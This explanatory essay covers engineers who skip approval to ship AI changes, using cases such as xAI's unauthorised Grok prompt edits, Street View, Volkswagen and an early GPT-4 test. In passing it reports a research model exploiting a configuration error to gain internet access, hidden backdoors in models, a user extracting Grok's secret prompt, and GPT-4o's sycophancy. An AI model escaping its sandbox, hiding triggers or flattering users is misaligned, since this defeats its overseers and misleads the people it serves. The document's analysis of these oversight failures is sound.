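# Individual engineers bypassing approval to deploy unsafe AI

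## How AI changes reach users, and what counts as a bypass

Companies that run AI systems constantly train new models, rewrite the models' instructions and connect them to more tools and data. Most of these companies have rules about who must approve a change before it reaches production, the live systems that users, customers or staff depend on. A unilateral bypass occurs when one person makes a change without getting someone else's approval, even though company rules require it. That person is usually an engineer, since engineers have the necessary access. The change might put a risky model in front of users, alter a standing instruction, or give an AI agent (a model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files) more access than its work requires.

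How much harm one person could do by bypassing approval depends on the route a change takes to users. Many people work on a new model before it reaches the public. Other changes involve only one or two people, and some of these alter a system's behaviour just as much as a new model does.

### The path of a new model

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. During research, the company trains models without live internet access and uses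 software to monitor what its most capable ones do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

Evaluation begins during training and continues afterwards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares company policies and lists evaluation timelines among their shared features. Its examples include tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of the model during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour.

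The decision then goes to company leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). But if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

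A model can fail to get sign-off. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic put that model through a 24-hour review before giving it to staff. Meta's definition covers only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", a wording that appears in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).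 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too. The second definition is more useful here, because a public model with free access to a company's servers poses a different risk from the same model in a chat window.

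Companies often release a change to outsiders in stages, giving it to a small share of users or machines first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners in June 2026, though in that case at the Trump administration's request (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Public release comes last, after the company runs more tests and reviews any alerts from internal use.

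### Shorter paths

A system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it, shapes every answer. Software attaches the prompt to each conversation, so an edit can reach all users within minutes, without retraining the model. One added sentence can change which subjects the model avoids or what it agrees to help with. Engineers on the product team can typically make the edit. If the company keeps the prompt with its code, one colleague usually has to review the change, but an edit made in an administrative console may need no review. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for the conduct of its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Even people who want closer oversight tend to treat these edits as small. Under the reporting scheme that Delaney and colleagues propose, updating a system prompt does not by itself oblige a company to reassess an internal model, although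 they warn that many minor changes can add up to a notably riskier system.

Changing a configuration flag is quicker still. A flag is a named setting that software reads as it runs, and it may determine which version of a model answers or whether a content filter is on. Engineers build flags for safety as much as for convenience, because the on-call engineer can turn off a faulty new feature without waiting for a software release. But an engineer who can cut a rollout from 1 per cent of users to zero can often raise it to 100 per cent with the same control. The team that runs a service can normally change its flags. Approval practices vary widely, and many companies let the on-call engineer act alone because waiting for approval could prolong an outage.

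A third shortcut delivers changes to the company's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how AI companies often use "helpful-only" models in research, which comply with any request because developers have left out the usual refusals. Internal users may also be able to edit system prompts and change which tools a model connects to, and the model may have permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. The researchers who built a variant, or the administrators who manage access to it, can typically give a colleague access. Formally, this takes more approval than a prompt edit. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model may be approved for internal use once the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, and only authorised personnel may access unreleased models. The company also lists multi-party approval among its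 controls on unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a model is approved, though, adding one more person is likely to be a routine access request that a single administrator can grant.

Giving credentials to an agent may be the easiest change. A credential is a password, key or token that lets software act on another system. An engineer who runs a coding agent can lend it her own, and the agent can then do almost anything she can do, faster than she can watch. A request for a separate account for the agent will usually go to a security team or the system's owner, but she can lend the agent a key she already holds without asking anyone, even if the rules require her to ask. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose which uses of internal models they prohibit, such as letting a model deploy code to production by itself or giving it unsupervised access to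 customer data.

Companies often require a second person to approve changes to ordinary code. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* reports that OpenAI requires several people to approve code before anyone merges it into the branch the company deploys from. Whether such a rule covers a prompt, a flag or a credential depends largely on where a company keeps it. AI companies publish a fair amount about how they approve models, but very little about who may edit a prompt.

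### Rules, exceptions and bypasses

Change management is what engineers call the rules and tools that control who may alter a live system, what checks must come first, and what record is kept. Its basic terms are older than AI.

Two-person approval means a change takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees. It can catch mistakes as well as misconduct, provided the second person reads the change.

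Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access their current task needs. Under this rule, an engineer who works on billing could not edit the chatbot's prompt, either by accident or on purpose.

Emergency access is a permitted way to skip normal approval in an urgent case, with a log and a review afterwards. An engineer may use it to shut off a failing model, but using it to ship a feature early breaks the rules.

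A unilateral bypass is a breach of procedure, whatever its results. It can turn out to be harmless or even useful. A reckless change doesn't count as a bypass if the company lets engineers make it alone. A company with no approval rules therefore has no bypasses, and a low count may result from having few rules as easily as from good conduct.

People often confuse bypasses with other failures, most commonly with bad decisions that were approved. If OpenAI's leadership rejected its Safety Advisory Group's advice and released a model that then caused harm, the release might be a serious mistake, but it would not be a bypass, because leadership would have the authority to approve it.

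A vice-president who waives a review commits a bypass only if the rules don't let her waive it. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to approve certain decisions, and a chief executive who went ahead without their approval would be committing a bypass like anyone else. The same policy recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers restrict the ability of insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" to get around internal usage rules.

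A misconfiguration that nobody noticed involves no decision to bypass approval. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By that account, no engineer had chosen to give the model access. The distinction is less clear if a change that skipped review introduced the error, which is one reason investigators care about logs.

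Someone who steals a model copies its weights out of the company. Delaney and colleagues point out that whoever holds the copy can then train away its safety measures and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. A bypass changes what the company itself is running, so the company can still reverse the change once it finds out. Both are insider threats in the broad sense, which covers any harm that someone with legitimate access does, whether or not they intend it.

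Shadow IT is a related term for software that staff use for work without their employer's approval, and shadow AI refers to AI tools and agents used in the same way. Some shadow AI changes a live system, such as an unapproved agent connected to the customer database, but pasting meeting notes into an unapproved chatbot does not.

A skunkworks is a small team that management has exempted from normal procedures. Its members may skip reviews required of everyone else, and this doesn't count as a bypass because management agreed to it beforehand.

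Bootlegging is work that staff hide from management. A bootleg project becomes a unilateral bypass only when someone puts it into production without the approval it needs.

### Why people do it

Engineers with different motives can bypass approval in much the same way, as these invented cases illustrate. A helpful engineer learns on a Saturday that a support chatbot is refusing to give out a crisis-line number. Her reviewer is offline, so she loosens the system prompt herself, and the chatbot also starts answering questions it should refuse. A hurried engineer with a customer demonstration on Monday flips a flag that sends all traffic to a model that has completed only half its tests, intending to file the paperwork afterwards. A new hire who doesn't know that agents need the security team's consent gives a coding agent his own key to the production database. A hostile engineer who is about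 to lose his job switches off a content filter before he leaves.

Most writing on insider threats focuses on hostile insiders, whose usual motives range from personal grievance to espionage. Delaney and colleagues also concentrate on deliberate harm, but they ask companies to report breaches of security protocol "whether or not malicious intent was established". That seems right, since an investigator usually finds the breach long before the motive, and people act from mixed motives. The engineer with the Monday demonstration, for example, probably also thinks he is helping.

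Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Training might have stopped the new hire but would not have stopped the man with the grudge. A faster reviewer might have stopped the engineer with the chatbot. A technical block that no one person can lift would have stopped any of them, but it would also slow everyone else's work somewhat.

### Three views of the risk

One view is that a single engineer with ordinary access can change how a widely used AI system behaves before anyone else reviews the change, so companies should make this impossible. A second view is that most unsafe deployments are authorised by executives who know the risks, and that worrying about rogue engineers draws attention away from the people who have the power to release. A third is that engineers bypass approval when it delays them by days, so a company that adds another layer of sign-off after each incident should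 expect more incidents.

These claims could all be true, since a lone engineer might be capable of great harm even if executives approve most of the harmful releases and slow reviews provoke most of the bypasses. The disagreement is over what to fix first. That depends on how often engineers bypass approval, how much damage follows compared with fully approved releases, and whether existing controls stop a change made by one engineer or only record it. It also depends on whether faster approval would reduce bypasses or just lead reviewers to approve more changes with less scrutiny. These facts are hard to get.

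## The view that one engineer is enough

The case for worrying about lone engineers rests on changes that reach users quickly, such as an edit to a prompt or a flag that one person can make in minutes. It doesn't require one engineer to train and launch a leading model alone, which she could not do. The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which twice in 2025 blamed an employee for altering the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without proper approval.

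### Two edits to Grok's prompt

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days its answers were embarrassing the company. On X, the social network that Musk also owns, users posted answers in which Grok called Musk a leading spreader of misinformation and listed Donald Trump among people who deserved the death penalty. Staff dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Somebody at xAI dealt with the misinformation answers in much the same way. The new line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

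One user found the line by asking Grok to print the instructions it followed when answering a question about who spread the most disinformation on X, eWeek reported. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his post, which said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the company reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk had no part in it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He explained the motive by saying, "They saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help."

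Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Apparently they could not, or not entirely, since Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder reported that it slipped through review before a larger update went live. The two statements are consistent if the employee included the line among other edits without telling anyone, and a reviewer approved them all without noticing it.

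If that is what happened, the February edit may not count as a unilateral bypass, because the employee had the approval that xAI's rules required. It still supports the worry about lone engineers, though less directly, because a second person had to approve the edit and let it through, even though it was only about ten words of plain English.

The second incident is a clearer example of a bypass. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For much of that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has repeatedly promoted and the South African government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) describes users who asked about a streaming service's new name, video games and baseball, and received replies about South African racial politics. When Jen Golbeck,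 a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?", it replied with a discussion of attacks on white farmers.

The replies had apparently stopped spreading by Thursday. Late that day, nearly two days after the edit, xAI published an explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full. xAI said an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policies, and admitted that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented".

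xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that outsiders could comment on every change. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. Both measures shorten the time between a bad edit and its reversal. Only the remaining promise, extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", would prevent the edit in the first place, and that is what the existing review should already have done. The company had also had a warning. Three months earlier, users had shown it that an employee's bad idea could reach everyone who spoke to Grok.

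The edit may have done more than its author intended. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, may have affected its answers about the Holocaust too. At the time of that report, xAI had not said whether the two were connected. But the explanation is plausible, and it illustrates a risk of lone edits that has little to do with motive. An author thinking about one topic can't easily foresee how a new sentence will affect conversations about others, and someone bypassing review at three in the morning is unlikely to have tested it.

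### Whether to believe xAI

xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an individual. VentureBeat noted that the company gave no name and no technical detail about how the change got past its approval process, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The inserted opinion also matched Musk's own, which led some people to suspect him. The investor Paul Graham, writing before xAI's explanation, thought the behaviour looked like a bug from a recently applied patch, which would make it a change the company wanted and then botched.

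A Rolling Stone journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk. Grok answered that this was unlikely because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The answer is not evidence of who edited the prompt, since a chatbot has no access to that information, but the reasoning is sound. If Musk had wanted the line in the prompt, he could have ordered it, and the edit would then have been authorised, whatever xAI called it afterwards.

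xAI's account is somewhat credible, because admitting that an employee could get around prompt review was embarrassing, and the company could have blamed a software fault instead. It seems likely that somebody did skip the review, but it is not known on whose behalf. This uncertainty matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for whether one person's edit is enough, because on any of these accounts a single change to a few lines of text altered Grok's public behaviour before anyone stopped it.

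According to another, unconfirmed story, xAI staff accepted an outsider's edit to the company's prompts soon after it put them on GitHub. If this is true, staff were as inattentive under the new review process as they had been in February.

### A car and a training run

xAI could undo its edits within minutes of deciding to, and the damage was mostly to its reputation and to public argument on X. Unapproved software in a car can do worse. In 2011 Anthony Levandowski was in charge of hardware for Project Chauffeur, the secret Google division that later became the self-driving company Waymo. Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker in 2018 that Levandowski had altered the software in Google's cars so that he could take them on routes that were otherwise forbidden. Salon (2018) and Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* both retell the story. Isaac Taylor, another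 executive on the project, was on paternity leave at the time. When Taylor returned and learned of the change, the two men had a shouting match, and Levandowski urged him to come for a ride in one of the altered cars. The ride ended in a crash that severely injured his colleague. Salon calls the crash unreported.

Levandowski stayed at Google for years afterward, then left to found his own self-driving company, which Uber bought. Duhigg's article quotes his view that if your job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". The San Francisco broadcaster KQED later repeated the line in an account of his career.

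Levandowski was senior enough that subordinates might have hesitated to stop him, so the case is better evidence about leaders who ignore restrictions than about junior staff with too much access. Duhigg also published after Waymo had sued Uber over files that Levandowski allegedly took with him, and some of the people who described the events of 2011 may have had reasons to remember them unkindly. Even so, the reported sequence is hard to dismiss. Software limited where the cars could drive, one man with access removed that limit while a colleague who would have objected was away, and someone got hurt before anyone restored it.

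The hostile case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It alleges that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian, unhappy with how the company allocated resources, tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance dismissed him in August and then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 of the specialised chips used for training and caused millions of dollars in damage. The company called this exaggerated and said its online services were not affected, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

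These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and ByteDance says nothing harmful reached users, so the case does not show a lone insider putting unsafe AI into production. It suggests, however, that such a person could be as junior as an intern. Interns often need real access to training code to do useful work, and this one allegedly kept interfering for weeks.

### The arithmetic of many hands

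These cases show that one person can do it, and the chance that somebody will depends partly on how many people are able to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which each member of a group can act alone, whatever the others think. Their examples include scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and a sports team planning a surprise party that any player can spoil by telling the coach. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse.

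If each of n people independently has probability p of acting without approval, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, suppose a hundred engineers can edit a prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making an unapproved edit in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

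| People with access | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The values of p are illustrative, since it is harder to establish how often engineers really bypass approval. The table shows how quickly individual reliability stops helping as more people get access. To keep the same overall risk, a company with 500 people who have access would need each of them to be far more careful than a company with ten would.

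Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model in which everyone wants to do good but can make honest mistakes. Each person's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful, with a true value of −1 on a scale where a typical error has size 1, one person working alone will mistake it for a good idea about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about half, and with five it is 58 per cent.

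The bare formula leaves out that the person who acts is the one who overestimated the benefits most, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the item. A company's engineers can therefore be sensible on average while the least sensible one sets its prompt. Most xAI staff would presumably have seen that shielding the company's owner from criticism would look terrible, but one new colleague thought it would help and made the change.

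According to the paper, a conscientious person should set a higher threshold for acting when others could take the same step. Under one set of assumptions, someone who knows that one other person could take it should act only if her estimate of its value exceeds 0.54, instead of zero. With four people in the group, the threshold rises to 1. The paper says real people probably can't do such calculations and suggests simpler norms, such as deferring to an existing institution or taking a majority vote. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". An approval rule for prompt edits serves the same purpose without requiring anyone to reason about probabilities, because the most optimistic engineer no longer decides alone.

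The same mathematics is also a reason not to require many approvers. If any one of ten reviewers can veto a change, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and useful changes will be rejected too often.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that people who defied their peers have sometimes been right. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that a bias towards rash action can exist even where other pressures hold people back too much. For an engineer, the closest equivalent is probably breaking a rule to shut down something harmful, though emergency access already allows for many such cases.

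### Where the model fits badly

Engineers at one company read the same angry posts and work towards the same launch date, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose that in nine years out of ten none of the hundred engineers is tempted, and that in the tenth, a crisis year, each has a 10 per cent chance of making an unapproved edit. Each engineer's average chance is still 1 per cent a year. But the chance of at least one such edit in a year picked at random drops from 63 per cent to about 10, because the edits are concentrated in the crisis year, when the company should expect about ten. The simple formula therefore overstates the risk in ordinary years and understates it in a crisis.

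People also learn from each other's failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), which is about how developers could justify claims that an AI system is safe, rejects the same formula for a set of AI subsystems that might each cause a disaster. If developers catch one subsystem making an attempt, they will watch the others more closely, so the better measure is the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches it or an earlier one. The argument applies reasonably well to staff, since a company that has just suffered a rogue edit should be harder to surprise again. At xAI, however, publicly blaming an employee in February did not prevent the incident in May. Learning also depends on someone noticing the first attempt.

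Unequal access mostly lowers the risk. The calculation should count only the people who can make the change, who may be a small fraction of the engineers at a large company. If only five of a hundred engineers can edit the prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so without approval, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. Least privilege, the practice of giving people only the access they need, reduces risk in this way.

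The risk is slightly higher when some engineers are more reckless than others, and a company that measured only its average engineer would miss this. If each of a hundred engineers has a 1 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 63 per cent. If one has a 50 per cent chance and the other 99 have about half a per cent each, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one acts rises to about 70 per cent.

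The paper assumes that everyone means well, which seems to fit the February edit. The ByteDance intern, if the allegations are true, intended to do damage rather than misjudging the value of his actions. The formula still applies to people like him, because it doesn't depend on why someone acts. But the paper's gentler remedies, such as sharing information, reflecting on one's own fallibility and deferring to colleagues, don't work on them, because these remedies require people to want to be restrained.

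Finally, most unapproved edits probably do little harm. If one in twenty caused serious harm, the 63 per cent chance of an unapproved edit would become roughly a 5 per cent chance of a seriously harmful one, but nobody knows whether one in twenty is close to the true rate. Even with these uncertainties, more people with unchecked access means more risk, and the person who acts will tend to be the one whose judgement is most mistaken.

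### Changes that users cannot see

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still argue that one engineer may be able to cause a scandal but not a disaster, if the company can undo a bad change quickly. Users spotted both of the Grok edits, and xAI reversed them within days at most.

Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They write that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, but that bad consequences may occur before anyone notices the problem if they are not obvious. The Grok edits had unusually obvious effects, because the chatbot brought up South African farmers in public replies to people who had asked about baseball, on a network that many journalists use.

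Even then, detection depended partly on luck. Golbeck thought someone had clearly hard-coded the response and "made a mistake" that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, a more competent edit would have changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, and fewer people would have found those answers strange. In February, users found the line because Grok printed its own prompt. The Decoder noted that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the text from cluttering ordinary answers, but if Grok had followed the instruction more reliably, the edit would have stayed hidden for longer.

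Published prompts help only if they are complete and the change was made in the prompt. In April 2025 Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that the company might be using other controls, such as further training, which outsiders cannot inspect. Nothing suggests that a lone employee was responsible, but the episode shows that a chatbot's answers on a sensitive subject can change without a visible change in the published prompt.

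Another lapse occurred in July, after Grok had begun producing antisemitic replies. An explanation of the failure quoted a line of the system prompt about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on that history to catch a rogue edit would have missed this instruction.

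The changes that are hardest to notice are those made to the model itself. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Until then the model passes its tests. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on detecting and removing trojans, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and asked research teams to identify which had them. Searching a model's weights for statistical oddities worked best on small models. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger worked better as models grew, but took far more computing power. According to the report, traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models,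 the kind behind chatbots. Completely removing a known trojan without harming the model's normal performance remained unsolved.

Reese and colleagues note that insiders already have the access an outside attacker would first have to steal, and they cite the ByteDance intern as a sign that even junior staff could threaten a model. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because ByteDance alleged disruption, not a hidden backdoor. The programme also gave its teams a harder task than a company would face with its own model. It assumed that a model's buyer knew little about how the seller had trained it, whereas a developer can search its own code history and training data for signs of tampering. Planting a good backdoor also takes skill, and an engineer who is only trying to help or save time has no reason to plant one.

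Arguments that rely on hidden changes have an unavoidable weakness, because undiscovered changes can't be counted and there may be very few of them. But the speed with which xAI reversed two conspicuous edits is little evidence of how long a discreet one would last, and user complaints are a safeguard only against changes that users can see.

Finding a hidden flaw would not necessarily show who caused it. The IARPA teams found that models often develop trojan-like weaknesses without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. If a model behaved oddly in response to one strange phrase, the cause might be sabotage by a colleague or an accident of training, and an investigator might not be able to tell which from the model alone.

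## The view that unsafe deployments are mostly authorised

xAI is one of several companies that have blamed an embarrassment on a single employee. People who regard rogue engineers as a distraction point out that investigators who look into such stories often find managers who approved the work, or who knew about it and let it continue. If most unsafe deployments have already passed whatever approval the company requires, stricter rules for individual engineers would not have stopped them.

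### Google's Street View cars

In May 2010 Google admitted that the cars photographing streets for its Street View maps had also been recording internet traffic from Wi-Fi networks without passwords. This included content that people were sending and receiving as a car drove past. The company had wanted a list of Wi-Fi networks and their positions, which a phone can use to work out where it is. In Google's *WiFi data collection update* (2010), Alan Eustace, who ran engineering and research, traced the problem to code that an engineer had written for an experimental project in 2006. "Quite simply, it was a mistake," he wrote. Within days, The Register's *Google's WiFi snoop* (2010) pointed out that it was unclear who else at the company had known.

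Google first said that it had collected only fragments, then admitted in October 2010 that it had whole emails and passwords. *Google Staff Knew Street View Cars Were Collecting Private Data* (Burt, 2012) reported that company officials had insisted a single rogue engineer was responsible. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an investigation in October 2010 and published a heavily redacted report in April 2012. Google released a nearly complete version two weeks later.

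The fuller version of the FCC report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, was hard to reconcile with the story of a lone engineer. In October 2006 the engineer, whom the New York Times later identified as Marius Milner, gave the whole Street View team a design document noting that Google would log payload data. He told two other engineers on the project, one of them a senior manager, that he was collecting it. The FCC also accused Google of withholding an email in which he openly discussed his review of the data with a senior manager.

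Milner's colleagues said they had not known that the code collected payload data. Managers told the FCC that they never read his document, and one senior manager said he had approved it before it was written. Another engineer remembered receiving the document but did not recall the part about payload data. A third, who had checked the code line by line for bugs, said he did not notice what it collected. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, said that five engineers had installed the code in the cars and that everyone involved claimed to have learned of the collection only in April or May 2010.

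All of these people may have been telling the truth, since busy people skim long documents and a programmer looking for bugs may not ask what the program is for. But if so, Google's design document, managerial approval and line-by-line code review did not lead anyone to ask whether the company should be recording strangers' emails.

Milner does not seem to have been hiding anything. He had considered privacy and judged the risk small, because a car would not stay near any one user for long and Google would not show the raw data to anybody. He also wrote himself a reminder to discuss privacy with a company lawyer. In The Laboratorium's *Google’s Wardriving* (2012), the law professor James Grimmelmann called this more ethical reflection than most programmers manage and blamed Milner's managers, who never checked that he had spoken to the lawyer. Grimmelmann wrote that the manager who approved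 a document before it was written had shown "complete failure to understand the purpose of managerial review".

It is harder to say whether this was a unilateral bypass. Members of the Street View team told the FCC that engineers could modify the project's code without asking project managers, so Milner did not need their approval to add the code. But according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Google contravened Canadian privacy law, investigation finds*, company policy required him to send his design documents to the lawyer reviewing the project, and he failed to do so. Milner therefore bypassed legal review, though he did so in front of colleagues who could have stopped him.

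Regulators and campaigners disagreed about how much blame the company deserved. The UK's Information Commissioner found "a serious lack of management oversight" but too little evidence that Google intended, as a company, to collect personal data, according to SCL's *Street View* (2013). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *FCC Investigation of Google Street View* that the FCC's full report proves Google intercepted the data intentionally and for business purposes. The evidence fits the British conclusion better, because one engineer meant to collect the data and there is no sign that any manager made a decision about it. However, the engineer, Milner, invoked his right not to incriminate himself, so the FCC never heard his account of what his managers understood. The FCC's *Google Inc* notice records that the $25,000 fine was for repeatedly failing to respond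 to a letter of inquiry, not for the collection itself.

### Volkswagen's "couple of software engineers"

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Michael Horn, who ran the company's US business, testified to Congress about the software in October 2015. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said it was the work of "a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason" and that, to his knowledge, no board meeting had authorised it.

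Other evidence already cast doubt on this. Volkswagen had suspended ten senior managers after an internal investigation, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's U.S. head*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Volkswagen's US chief testifies he was unaware of emissions cheat* reports that Horn, while stressing that he was speculating, told the same hearing that there had been "pressure in the system to get resolutions" as well as pressure on costs. Either kind of pressure would suggest that the cheating was not just two engineers acting on a whim.

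In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen executives of fraud. DW reported that two received prison terms and two suspended sentences. According to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, got four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, got two years and seven months. The scheme had cost drivers €2.1 billion. According to Heise's *Emissions fraud*, the court held managers and senior engineers responsible for the fraudulent programming.

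An engineer who writes cheating software with the backing of the head of diesel development has not bypassed his superiors, even if Horn's narrower claim, that no board meeting authorised the software, is true. Requiring a second signature would not have prevented the fraud, because the people entitled to sign were part of it.

### An early GPT-4 in India

At AI companies, too, managers have made or backed some of the most criticised decisions. One example began in late 2022, when Microsoft was testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into the test without the board's approval. He was repeating what he had heard from others.

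Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the newspaper published its story, he said further investigation had shown that Bing ran small trials mixing in results from an earlier version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later. The central fact is fairly secure because the company conceded it after first denying it. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's board of directors either, and that one of its members learned of the test from an employee in a hallway.

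The harm is less certain. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude and erratic chatbot called Sydney, a name that became notorious when Bing's chatbot launched more widely the following February. It is not clear which model produced the replies.

The India test skipped a required approval, so it was not fully authorised. But no public account attributes it to a lone engineer, and a trial of a new search engine in a foreign country normally needs a team, a budget and managers' consent. It looks more like one company bypassing its agreement with another. Microsoft ran the servers, so the joint board probably had no practical way to stop a test it did not know about. Two-person approval inside Microsoft would not have helped, since many people there presumably agreed to it.

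### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of an updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is a clearer case, because everyone followed the procedure. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and, according to OpenAI, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a candid explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a few days later.

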